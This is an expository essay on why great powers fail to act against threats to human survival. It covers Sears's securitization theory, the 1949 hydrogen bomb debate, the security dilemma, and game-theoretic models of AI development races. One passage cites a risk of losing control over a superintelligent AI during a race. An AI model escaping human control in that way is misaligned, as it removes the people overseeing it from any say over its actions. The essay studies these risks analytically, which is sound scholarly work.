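# How great-power rivalry turns threats to human survival into questions of national security

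## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Some dangers, nuclear war among them, could end humanity or cause civilization to collapse. Scholars of international relations have asked why the great powers so often fail to remove these species-level threats, even though they are the states best placed to do so. Great powers are states whose choices can decide whether collective action on a threat succeeds. One answer is that distrust makes each great power see its rival as more dangerous than the threat they both face. Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, made this argument in his doctoral dissertation. Its abstract, which the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces, attributes failure to conditions in which "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

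The American debate over the hydrogen bomb illustrates the claim. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That autumn the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons work, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, replied on 30 October that no member would endorse pursuing it with high priority. Six members wrote that a bomb with no inherent limit on its power posed an "intolerable" threat to the future of the human race, and that it would be best if nobody ever made one. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who signed a separate opinion, called the weapon's existence a danger to humanity as a whole.

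On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the country's senior military officers, also used the word "intolerable", but they applied it to Soviet possession of a hydrogen bomb "without such possession by the United States". They mentioned "social, psychological and moral objections" to building the bomb and judged that military considerations decisively outweighed them. The danger to the human race, which was the scientists' main concern, is not listed separately among the Chiefs' conclusions and could be covered only as one of those objections.

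### Securitization and its parts

Both documents are attempts at securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts extraordinary measures against it. The term comes from a group of European scholars known as the Copenhagen School. McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, traces it to Ole Wæver's work in the mid-1990s and to a 1998 book he wrote with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde.

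| Part | General Advisory Committee | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Scientists advising the government | Senior military officers |
| Referent object (the thing to keep safe) | Humanity | The United States |
| Threat | The bomb, whoever owns it | A bomb that only the Soviet Union owns |
| Audience | The Atomic Energy Commission and, behind it, the president | The Secretary of Defense and, behind him, the president |
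| Extraordinary measure | Renounce a whole class of weapon | Find out whether the weapon can work, under the strictest secrecy |

A successful securitization shows that somebody portrayed a danger persuasively, not that the danger is real, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. A serious harm can also fail to register as a security matter at all. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay criticizing Leopold Aschenbrenner's writing on AI and national security, gives a hypothetical example. Country A builds a coal plant near the border, and its smoke kills ten citizens of country B every year. Nobody expects B to bomb the plant, but if A fired a missile that killed five, bombing the launch site would become a serious option.

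McDonald separates a securitizing move, in which someone declares a threat to survival, from a securitization, which also needs the audience's consent. The scientists of 1949 made a securitizing move but failed to persuade the president. Consent is hard to observe, which is a weakness in the theory. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *'Securitization' revisited*, report that scholars have no agreed test for it and that one speaker may face several audiences with different powers. They cite research on the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair lacked public support but won the vote in Parliament. They suggest looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose agreement empowers someone to act. For secret weapons programmes that audience can be very small, and in the hydrogen bomb case it was ultimately Truman.

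Scholars also disagree about whether securitization explains events or only describes how people talk about them. Guzzini (2011), in *Securitization as a causal mechanism*, argues that the Copenhagen School left this unclear, and that research in its tradition relies on causal mechanisms in practice. The claim about great powers needs the causal reading, because if officials choose a policy for other reasons and then justify it in the language of national survival, that language doesn't explain the policy.

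### Why states are easier to mobilize than humanity

Macrosecuritization is securitization on behalf of something larger than a state. During the Cold War this could be the "free world" or socialism, each of which had an enemy and behaved much like a very big nation. The relevant case here is humanity as a whole, and Buzan and Wæver expected securitization on its behalf to be difficult. Their *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) restates the Copenhagen School's view that states and similar political units can easily construct each other as threats, while people who speak for the whole world struggle to find an audience. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the likely reason: a state faces a clearly defined "other", which strengthens its members' sense of who they are.

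A nation can usually identify a threat to its security with a foreign rival, but humanity as a whole has no rival of this kind. In 1949, anyone warning of a Soviet bomb could point to a foreign government, while Oppenheimer's committee was warning about the hydrogen bomb, a weapon its own government was considering building.

No world body has both the authority to declare a threat on humanity's behalf and the means to act on it, so the outcome rests with the great powers, as Sears argues. He calls the bad outcome macrosecuritization failure. According to the definition that *Against Aschenbrenner* quotes from him, this occurs when a speaker with a reasonable claim to legitimacy frames an issue as an existential threat to humanity and offers a way out through extraordinary action, but states then do too little to reduce or neutralize the danger. A treaty that removes half the danger may still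 count as a failure. The definition also doesn't specify a cause, so a long list of failures would not by itself show that rivalry produced them.

### The causal chain

The claim about rivalry supplies the missing cause, in four links:

1. Rivalry between great powers breeds distrust.
2. Distrust makes leaders readier to accept a national framing, which describes a danger by what it means for one state's survival or power, than a humanity framing, which describes it by what it means for human survival.
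3. Leaders who think in national terms choose policies that gain an advantage over the rival or deny one to it.
4. Those policies leave the shared threat in place.

Sears calls the two framings national securitization and humanity securitization, and allows that domestic politics and leaders' beliefs also affect which one prevails.

A national framing takes one of two forms. Officials may treat the danger as an advantage to hold, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff did when they wrote that the hydrogen bomb would be an offensive weapon of the greatest known power and would add flexibility to war plans. Or they may treat it as a vulnerability to remove, as Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission did in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. He argued that the United States "must be as completely armed as any possible enemy" and so should not unilaterally give up a weapon that an enemy could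 be expected to acquire.

The two forms differ in what would satisfy the speaker. A government that only wants to close a gap could, in principle, accept a verified ban on both sides, because neither would then have the weapon. Strauss objected to renouncing the bomb *unilaterally*, which leaves room for such a ban. A government that wants the advantage would gain nothing from one. In practice the two forms are hard to separate. The Chiefs used both in a single memorandum, and an observer in Moscow could hardly have told which motive was driving the American programme. This is partly why steps that one state takes for its own safety alarm others, a problem known as the security dilemma.

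### Displacement, coexistence and service

A national framing can appear alongside concern for humanity as a whole. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (31 January 1950), Truman justified further work on the bomb by his duty as commander in chief to see that the country could defend itself. A few lines later, he said the work would continue until there was "a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy".

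Concern for humanity coexists with concern for national security if it still changes some of the decisions officials make. It has been displaced if it has dropped out, or if it survives only as a phrase or as an objection to be overruled. Truman's condition is hard to classify from its wording alone, because his own government would help decide which plans were satisfactory. The General Advisory Committee is a clearer case of coexistence. Its report opposed the hydrogen bomb but also urged the Commission to study ways of raising the output of fissionable material and to step up work on atomic weapons for tactical use. The committee's members cared about national defence, but they opposed this one weapon and thought the existing stockpile could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb well enough.

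National self-interest can also serve humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that fears AI could help someone build a biological weapon. To protect its own citizens, it makes developers limit what their models can do in biology, which also makes every other country a little safer. They compare this to germ warfare, where states dismantled their programmes for national security reasons before negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, goes further, arguing that because a nuclear catastrophe would destroy states along with everything else, humanity will be secure only if states frame its security as their own national interest.

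*Against Aschenbrenner* takes the opposite view. It argues that the two framings protect different referent objects, so they always compete over whose interest comes first, and that the usual tools of national security (military force, the balance of power) suit shared dangers badly. This is partly right, but the threat a state names seems to matter more than the referent object. Two states may both be protecting the nation, yet one that fears a pathogen wants to prevent an outbreak, as humanity does, while one that fears a rival's pathogen may want a pathogen of its own. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells come close to saying this when they conclude that the way officials frame the threat, and the measures they adopt, matter more than the choice of referent object. The claim about rivalry is strongest in this narrower form, that trouble starts when states treat the rival as the threat instead of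 the hazard.

### What would count against each link

If rivalry causes distrust, leaders should be more alarmed by the same capability when a rival has it than when an ally does, and their alarm should rise and fall with the competition. Evidence that rivals trusted each other's word while they were competing would count against the claim, as would evidence that distrust came first and caused the rivalry.

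The step from distrust to a national framing predicts that officials who reject a humanity framing will give the rival as their reason, and that the humanity framing will do better where trust is higher. Restraint between states that distrust each other would count against this step. Fermi and Rabi thought such restraint possible. In their annex to the General Advisory Committee report, they proposed an international pledge not to build the bomb, and judged it highly probable that physical means could detect another power's test even without control machinery. States need less trust when they can detect cheating. A leader who never believed in the shared danger would also count against the step. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which builds on Sears's work, notes that people in the 1940s disagreed about whether nuclear weapons threatened all humanity. By its account,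 Truman was only half persuaded by calls for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. If a leader has little fear of the weapon, fear of the rival has little to outweigh, so the explanation has to start with something other than distrust.

According to the claim, governments that frame a threat in national terms will race, keep secrets, try to hold the other side back, and stop considering joint restraint. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a present-day version in American AI policy, where talk of national security turns choices with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. A government that reasons in national terms and still chooses mutual restraint would be evidence against the claim. Biological weapons look like such a case, so national framing can at most tend to produce these results. The tendency should be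 strongest where officials name a rival as the threat and weakest where they name the hazard itself.

The last link is that the danger persists or grows *because of* policies of advantage or denial. This is a claim about results, so speeches and memoranda cannot settle it. If the danger outlasted a genuine agreement among the great powers, that would suggest that something else sustained it, such as cost or technical difficulty. A policy of denial that made everyone safer would be more direct evidence against the link. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give a hypothetical example in which Washington orders AI companies to guard the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of their best models purely to stop China from copying them. The same security would also keep those models away from terrorists.

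## Sears's theory of why great powers fail to act for human survival

Nathan Sears stated the claim about rivalry most fully in *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, a 2023 doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto. He asked why the great powers have agreed that some dangers threaten human survival and call for extraordinary action, but have not agreed about others that look just as grave. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, calls this an excellent puzzle. A theory that always predicts failure cannot solve it, because the great powers have sometimes agreed.

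Sears defended the dissertation in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023, *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears*) and hoped to turn it into a book, but he died in a fire in Montreal the following March, before he could revise his theory. The most developed criticism of his work appeared after his death, so replies to it have to come from his notes and other scholars.

### From existential security to the dissertation

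The theory grew out of a policy proposal. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) sought to design a security policy for dangers that come from human action and could cause at least the collapse of civilization and at worst human extinction. Governments could already choose between human security, which protects individual people, and national security, which protects the state. Sears argued that neither suited dangers on this scale and that applying national security to them could make them worse. He proposed keeping the basic form of security policy, in which a threat to survival justifies exceptional measures, but applying it to the survival of humankind instead of the state.

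A second article, *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* (2021), explains why national security is so poorly suited to these dangers. Sears modelled the argument on Marxism, replacing Marx's forces of production with "forces of destruction", the technologies that can kill people on a large scale. These determine which ways of protecting people can work, and so which political units and doctrines make sense. An army or a favourable balance of power could once protect a state from invasion, but neither can protect it from a war that destroys civilization, because every state would share the same fate. Sears called this shared fate "survival interdependence" and concluded that war, self-help and the nation-state no longer matched material conditions.

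In a further paper, summarized on *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears counted a state as a great power only if its own capabilities could threaten humanity's existence. He measured eight leading states against that standard for nuclear war, climate change and AI, and only China, Russia and the United States met it. This test differs from asking whose choices can decide whether collective action succeeds, but those three states would pass both. His standard also shows why agreement is so hard, since the governments that would have to remove the danger have the capabilities that create it, and they may value those capabilities.

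If national security no longer protects anyone from the worst dangers, why do governments keep relying on it? Sears suggested a very general answer in a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of intelligent life elsewhere when it seems likely to exist. In his account, intelligent species acquire the means to destroy themselves before they build political structures able to prevent it. That could explain unbroken failure, but the actual record is mixed. In his dissertation, Sears turned to how governments describe the danger, which varies from case to case.

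### The two framings side by side

Sears argued that two accounts of security compete inside each great power whenever a species-level threat appears.

| | Humanity framing | National framing |
|---|---|---|
| Referent object | All of humanity | The state |
| Source of the threat | The weapon, technology or environmental change | A rival state, or falling behind it |
| Remedy | Cooperation, mutual restraint, limits on sovereignty | Military strength, deterrence, the balance of power |

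The remedy a government favors depends on what it sees as the source of the threat. International control makes sense if the threat is atomic weapons themselves, but a government that fears an enemy will get them first sees it as a delay, or even a trap.

Sears argues that certain conditions favour either a humanity framing or a national framing of a threat. If the humanity framing prevails, it can "open space" for consensus among the great powers, but if the national framing prevails, their rivalries lead them to put national power ahead of human survival. Rivalry may therefore be present all along but govern policy only once the national framing has prevailed, whereas in a simpler version of the claim rivalry would produce that framing. Two hostile states can thus reach an agreement without refuting Sears. The Soviet Union and the United States, for example, were rivals throughout the negotiations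 on biological weapons. But the theory is also less purely about rivalry than its title suggests, because the outcome depends mostly on whatever determines which framing prevails.

### What tips the balance

Sears named three conditions: the stability of the distribution of power between states, the power and interests of domestic groups trying to persuade the government, and political leaders' beliefs about threats. He lists them in his abstract without giving the direction of each one's effect, but most of this can be inferred from the framings.

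A stable distribution of power should favour consensus, because a government that gives up a weapon can expect its rival to stay roughly where it was. When power is shifting, a government that shows the same restraint might permanently lose its position. A rising state has reason to refuse any agreement that freezes the present ranking, and a declining state has reason to keep whatever still gives it a lead. A new technology dangerous enough to threaten humanity often destabilises the distribution of power, so power tends to be least stable when the danger is new and states have invested little in the technology.

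"Stable" is also hard to measure. In 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. One could call that stable, because no other state came close, or unstable, because everyone expected the monopoly to end. The theory can explain why international control failed only if the situation counts as unstable, so it needs a rule for choosing that reading before the result is known.

The condition concerning domestic groups is which of them can reach decision-makers. In the hydrogen bomb debate, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had a more natural claim than the scientists to advise a president on defence. The groups' interests also matter, since a military service or a weapons laboratory gains money and standing from a national framing. Expert communities are the usual advocates of the humanity framing, and their success has varied by issue. Scientists had real influence over the response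 to the ozone hole and to nuclear winter, the prediction that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the planet. But the physicists who sought international control of atomic energy campaigned mostly after the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, by which time many had lost access to government.

If a well-placed lobby can decide the outcome, though, domestic politics might produce failure even when the foreign rival is not especially threatening. Sears could answer that such a lobby needs a rival to point to. This is plausible, but it would make rivalry an argument that domestic groups use, which is a weaker claim than that rivalry drives the policy.

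Leaders' beliefs about the hazard and their beliefs about the rival can each determine whether great powers reach a consensus. Consensus is most likely when leaders on both sides greatly fear the hazard and think the other side might keep its word, but a single government can prevent it. Stalin seems never to have considered international control, so very little might have changed even if Truman had been fully convinced.

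Sears held that macrosecuritization fails when these conditions favour the national framing. The abstract gives no rule for cases in which they conflict. If each of the three conditions can either help or hinder the humanity framing, there are eight possible combinations, and the theory makes a firm prediction only for the two in which all three agree. For the other six, an analyst has to know which condition counts most. Otherwise the analyst can too easily wait for the outcome and then stress the condition that fits it.

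### The ten episodes

Sears surveyed ten attempts to have a danger treated as a threat to all of humanity and studied three of them in depth. He judged that the great powers reached at least partial consensus in four of the ten.

| Episode | Outcome | Studied in depth |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | No consensus | Yes (1942–1946) |
| Proliferation of nuclear weapons | Consensus | |
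| Biological weapons | Consensus | Yes (1968–1972) |
| Ozone hole | Consensus | |
| Nuclear winter | Consensus | |
| Global warming | No consensus | |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | No consensus | |
| Artificial intelligence | No consensus | Yes (2014 onwards) |
| Climate emergency | No consensus | |
| Biodiversity loss | No consensus | |

The ten episodes involve only about six hazards, because four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. Two of the nuclear episodes ended in consensus and two did not, so the destructive power of the weapons can't by itself explain the difference.

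However, the great powers may have responded differently because of what each proposal required them to give up. International control and prohibition would both have required them to surrender their own nuclear weapons, or the freedom to build them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 mainly stopped other countries from acquiring any. It recognizes five nuclear-armed states and obliges them only to negotiate about disarmament. Even without the idea of securitization, one could predict that great powers would agree more readily to the smaller demand. Sears's theory may still be right about why they found the larger one unacceptable, but the contrast between these episodes doesn't show that the framing made the difference.

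The outcomes are also open to dispute. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. This contradicts Sears, who counts proliferation and nuclear winter as successes, unless one treats the spread of nuclear weapons, or the size of the arsenals, as a separate danger from the weapons themselves. Thousands of nuclear warheads still exist, so whether these episodes count as successes depends on how narrowly one defines the problem states were supposed to solve.

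### Whether the definition assumes the answer

Sears's definition of macrosecuritization failure includes the result that humanity is left in danger. The link between failure and danger is therefore true by definition, and no case study was needed to establish it. Anyone who argues that the national framing is dangerous because it leads to macrosecuritization failure still has to show that it leads to that failure.

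Defining "failure" to include the bad result is fairly harmless in itself, because Sears can still investigate what caused that result. Bankruptcy by definition includes being unable to pay one's debts, but whether a price war bankrupted a particular firm is still an open question.

His use of "consensus" is more troublesome. For threats to humanity, the audience whose consent counts is mainly the great powers. Their agreement that the danger is real and takes precedence is almost the same as the attempt's success, so it does little to explain that success. His claim that a framing "prevails" has the same problem. If a researcher infers from an arms race that the national framing prevailed, that framing cannot then explain the arms race.

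The best reply is to rely mainly on what researchers can observe before a decision: the distribution of power, the access of domestic groups, the beliefs of leaders, and the documents in which officials describe the threat. The Joint Chiefs' memorandum on the hydrogen bomb, for example, came two months before Truman announced his decision. A researcher could use such documents to classify how officials framed the threat without looking at what happened next. The researcher would then need separate evidence to establish whether governments agreed, and whether the danger then fell.

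Great powers can agree on a response to a threat without reducing the danger enough. Belfield asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success at all, given that the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme ever. The great powers did reach a consensus, which supports Sears's classification of the episode. But that classification may not fit his own definition of failure, which depends on whether the response reduced the danger enough.

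The definition also has trouble with the opposite case. Suppose that every appeal about the climate fails, but solar power becomes so cheap that countries switch from coal to save money. The danger would shrink, even though the appeals had not brought about the response. Sears's terms have no obvious place for a threat that ordinary politics or economics removes. The definition seems natural because failed appeals and continued danger usually occur together, but a theory about human survival should distinguish them.

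### Whether "humanity" can escape the state

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt the assumption in Sears's 2020 article that the idea of security can be moved from the state to the species without altering it. Sears wrote that its logic is "unchanged by variation in its empirical content". The modern idea of security took shape around the 1940s, when the United States and other countries replaced their ministries of war with national security institutions, and it kept practices from that setting, including emergency powers and a division of the world into "us" and "them". Wæver's early work on securitization was partly a warning to scholars who wanted to treat poverty or the environment as security issues without asking how those practices would affect either issue. On this view, declaring humanity's survival a security matter risks spreading national security practices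 worldwide.

Hobson and Corry argue that whoever decides what humanity needs acquires a kind of sovereign power, and that a dominant group of states could pursue its own interests while claiming to speak for everyone. They point out that people have committed a good deal of violence in the name of humanity and civilization, sometimes against those they refused to regard as fully human. Treating humanity as a single endangered population can also hide large differences in how much of the danger people produce and how exposed they are to it.

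Hobson and Corry's remaining worry is that emergency measures against risks, unlike those against threats, could become permanent. A threat is direct and close, like an army massing at the border, while a risk is a condition that might allow harm later. Emergency measures against a threat can end when the threat does, but risks never run out. Hobson and Corry cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" as a sign that this leads to surveillance of the entire planet and policing of people before they have done anything.

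Sears anticipated part of this problem. In September 2020 he sent Belfield reflections on an article about race and visions of the apocalypse, asking who defines humanity and for what purpose. He admitted that his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference" and wrote that treating existential risk as a global priority required a truly global discussion. Such a discussion might produce a fairer account of what humanity needs, but it would not solve the problem, because in his own theory the great powers still decide the outcome.

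Lewis-Jones argues that states should treat humanity's security as their own national interest. They could pursue it through better relations between the great powers and through "common security", in which rivals seek safety with each other instead of against each other. Nobody would need authority over the whole world, which addresses the fear of a global sovereign. The proposal does less to address the worry about powerful groups, because the strongest states would still be the ones negotiating.

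In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which falls under one of Sears's four successes, the powers that already had nuclear weapons agreed that it was dangerous for others to acquire them. That was probably true, and it also served their interests. Hobson and Corry would be right to see a hierarchy in the treaty, but it can favor these powers and still make nuclear war less likely.

Most of their critique concerns what governments *should* do, so it applies more to the 2020 proposal than to the 2023 explanation. The national framing could be the main cause of failure even if the humanity framing had serious dangers of its own. But one part of the critique does affect the explanation. If a powerful state can use "humanity" as cover for its own interests, its rivals have good reason to suspect that it is doing so. When the only country that has a weapon proposes to place it under international control,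 the other side may see an attempt to keep the lead. The humanity framing can then arouse the same distrust that Sears expected it to overcome, even when its proponents are sincere.

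## How distrust turns a shared danger into a national one

The security dilemma can make two governments fear each other even when neither wants to attack. John Herz, a German-born American political scientist, named the problem in 1950 and traced it to the lack of a higher authority that could protect states from one another. At about the same time, the British historian Herbert Butterfield wrote that a government's leaders know they mean no harm and assume everyone else knows it too, but foreigners cannot read their minds and have to judge them by their weapons.

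In 1949, during a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and compared nations that objected to it to guilty people who flee when nobody is chasing them. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes the exchange as an example of officials failing to see that their own precautions may frighten others. By their reasoning, a Soviet complaint about the treaty could only be evidence of guilt.

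Jervis began his analysis with the stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who suspects that another will leave has good reason to leave first. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player gains by betraying the other whatever the other does, so two players who meet only once would betray each other even if each trusted the other to cooperate. The claim that distrust makes great powers neglect a shared danger therefore fits a stag hunt, in which both sides would choose joint restraint if each could count on the other.

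Governments can also overlook the option of joint restraint. A British army memorandum of 1903 compared what would happen if Britain alone, Russia alone, or both built railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and favoured building. Jervis points out that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

### When arming frightens a rival

The security dilemma is worse in some periods than in others, and Jervis traced much of the difference to two variables. One is the offence-defence balance, meaning whether it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. The other is whether rivals can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones.

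| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones | Doubly dangerous: states that want only safety act like aggressors | A dilemma exists, but rivals can often feel safe at the same time |
| Rivals can tell them apart | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed; preparations for it give warning | Doubly stable |

When offence has the advantage, a state cannot wait to learn what its rival's new weapons are for, because the war may be over before it can respond. European leaders thought they were in this position before 1914. The war soon showed that trenches and machine guns favoured defence, so a mistaken belief in an offensive advantage can create the security dilemma as effectively as a real one.

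The second variable is whether defensive weapons can be distinguished from offensive ones. A fortress can stop an invader but cannot invade anyone. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended. Many technologies that could threaten humanity are more like the navy. A laboratory studying a pathogen to make a vaccine does much of the same work as one developing a weapon, and the same computers can train an AI model for medicine or for cyberattacks.

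Nuclear weapons partly reverse the categories of offence and defence. Neither side can protect its cities, but an attacker would be destroyed in retaliation, so the effect resembles an advantage for defence. A system that could protect cities then becomes an offensive weapon, because its owner could strike without fearing retaliation.

How vulnerable a state feels can matter as much as what it thinks of its rival. In Jervis's account of the hydrogen bomb debate, opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates of the programme believed that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two camps could have held identical views of Stalin's motives and still disagreed about the bomb.

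### Trust as a belief about motives

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd treats distrust as a matter of probability, which makes it easier to analyze. He defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. That belief can be wrong, and new evidence can change it.

Promises are poor evidence of peaceful intentions because an aggressor can make them too. A costly signal is an action that is easier for a peaceful state to take than for an aggressive one. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 without waiting for the West to do the same. A Soviet leader planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those troops.

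Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive. The rival then makes a concession that 80 percent of peaceful states would make but only 20 percent of aggressive ones. By Bayes' rule, the government should now put the chance that its rival is peaceful at 80 percent. If the rival had only given a friendly speech that 90 percent of peaceful states and 80 percent of aggressive ones would give, the estimate would have risen to about 53 percent.

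Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, describe an optimistic school which holds that peaceful states should always be able to find a signal that sacrifices enough to be credible but not so much that sending it is too risky. When the threat is to the whole species, the range of such signals may be narrow. Giving up a few old warheads proves little, while giving up a decisive weapon could be fatal if the rival turned out to be aggressive. Jervis suggested splitting a large bargain into small steps, so that betrayal at any one step does little harm. That works better for reducing stockpiles than for a technology whose first owner might gain a permanent advantage.

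### How much trust restraint requires

A small example can quantify the trust that restraint requires. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state, and its rival faces the same choices and values.

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 10 | 0 |
| State arms | 8 | 4 |

Both sides like mutual restraint best, so this is a stag hunt. Let *p* be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival restrains. Restraint is worth 10*p* on average, and arming is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Restraint is at least as good when

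10*p* ≥ 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 2/3.

A government that sees a 60 percent chance that its rival will show restraint will arm, because arming has an expected value of 6.4 and restraint only 6. If its rival reasons the same way, both end up with 4 instead of 10, and each can point to the other's weapons as proof that it was right. This can happen even if neither thinks the other is aggressive. A peaceful rival may arm because it doubts the state's own restraint, so *p* can be low even when trust in Kydd's sense is high. Concern about which side gains more from restraint, which the example leaves out, could raise the threshold further.

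Suppose an arms race exposes both sides to a catastrophe, which cuts the value of mutual arming from 4 to 2. The threshold then falls to 1/2. If the catastrophe cuts that value to 0, restraint is at least as good as arming whatever the rival does, because it earns 10 instead of 8 against a restrained rival, and both choices earn 0 against an armed one. In general, if mutual arming is worth *d* ≥ 0, the threshold is *d*/(*d* + 2).

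Distrust alone cannot explain why states would race toward certain common ruin. Even a government sure that its rival will arm gains nothing by arming too if the payoff when both arm is 0. For rivalry to produce such a race, leaders must also either doubt the danger, because scientists disagree or the costs seem distant, or hope to escape it, perhaps by winning before disaster strikes.

The humanity framing can help even without creating trust between enemies, because leaders who take the shared danger more seriously need less trust to choose restraint. But both governments have to take the danger seriously, and each has to know that the other does. If only one does, its rival will still arm unless the rival is at least two-thirds sure that the other government will show restraint.

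### Formal models of AI races

Several researchers have applied similar reasoning to a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks, or for superintelligence, which would greatly exceed human ability. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race makes great-power war, loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy more likely. They call this a trust dilemma, structured like a stag hunt.

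That conclusion depends on the payoffs. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) model what they take to be the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint against a racing rival 0. They then lower mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers a race would bring. Racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, so making the race more dangerous is not enough to remove the incentive to race.

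Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, because rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. If such doubts lowered the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, restraint would be the better choice once the chance that the rival shows restraint reached 1/2. They add that when a state races, its rival becomes more likely to race too, so the state partly controls *p*.

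Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive the kind of game from a few quantities. Two identical countries choose at the same moment between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, earning *A*, while the other earns *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, less than one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost *c*. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's expected reward by

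(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

If the extra reward exceeds the shared cost *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable, and the race becomes a coordination problem. For example, with *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 1/4, the extra reward is 2, so mutual caution is stable whenever *c* is above 2.

However large *c* becomes, accelerating remains the best reply to a rival that accelerates, because the country suffers *c* either way. Under the same assumption, subtracting *c* from every outcome in the stag hunt above except mutual restraint gives a threshold of 4/(6 + *c*). The threshold is 1/2 when *c* is 2 and 1/5 when *c* is 14, but it never reaches 0, so a government sure that its rival will race would race too. Racing in that case is reasonable only if coming first is still worth something after the shared loss. If the catastrophe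 killed everyone, the winner's reward would disappear and the government would have no reason to prefer racing.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose repeatedly between steady development and acceleration until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. This threat best supports caution when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and steady development benefits the countries more in the meantime than mutual acceleration. If AGI seems imminent, the countries have less future cooperation to lose, so the threat deters them much less.

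Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful result by tying the danger to the winner's conduct. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that pauses and still wins causes none. They measure the cost of catastrophe in multiples of the value of winning safely. For two equally capable states, their formulas give the following minimum costs at which pausing pays:

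| Conditions | If the rival pauses | Even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technological uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage for the winner, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Both states race below the lower figure in each row. Between the two figures, they will pause together if they trust each other. Above the higher figure, each pauses regardless. Uncertainty helps because it makes a sprint less likely to decide who wins.

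In an unequal race, by contrast, the leader may pause while the laggard keeps racing. Under the conditions in the first row, a leader with an 88 percent chance of winning if both pause would pause even against a racing rival once the cost reached about 1.4. The laggard would keep racing against a paused leader until the cost reached about 3.6. A wide gap can thus make it easier to persuade one side to pause but harder to persuade both. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarizes an earlier model by Stafford and colleagues in which the danger is particularly high when competitors are closely matched. The effect of a gap therefore depends on the model used.

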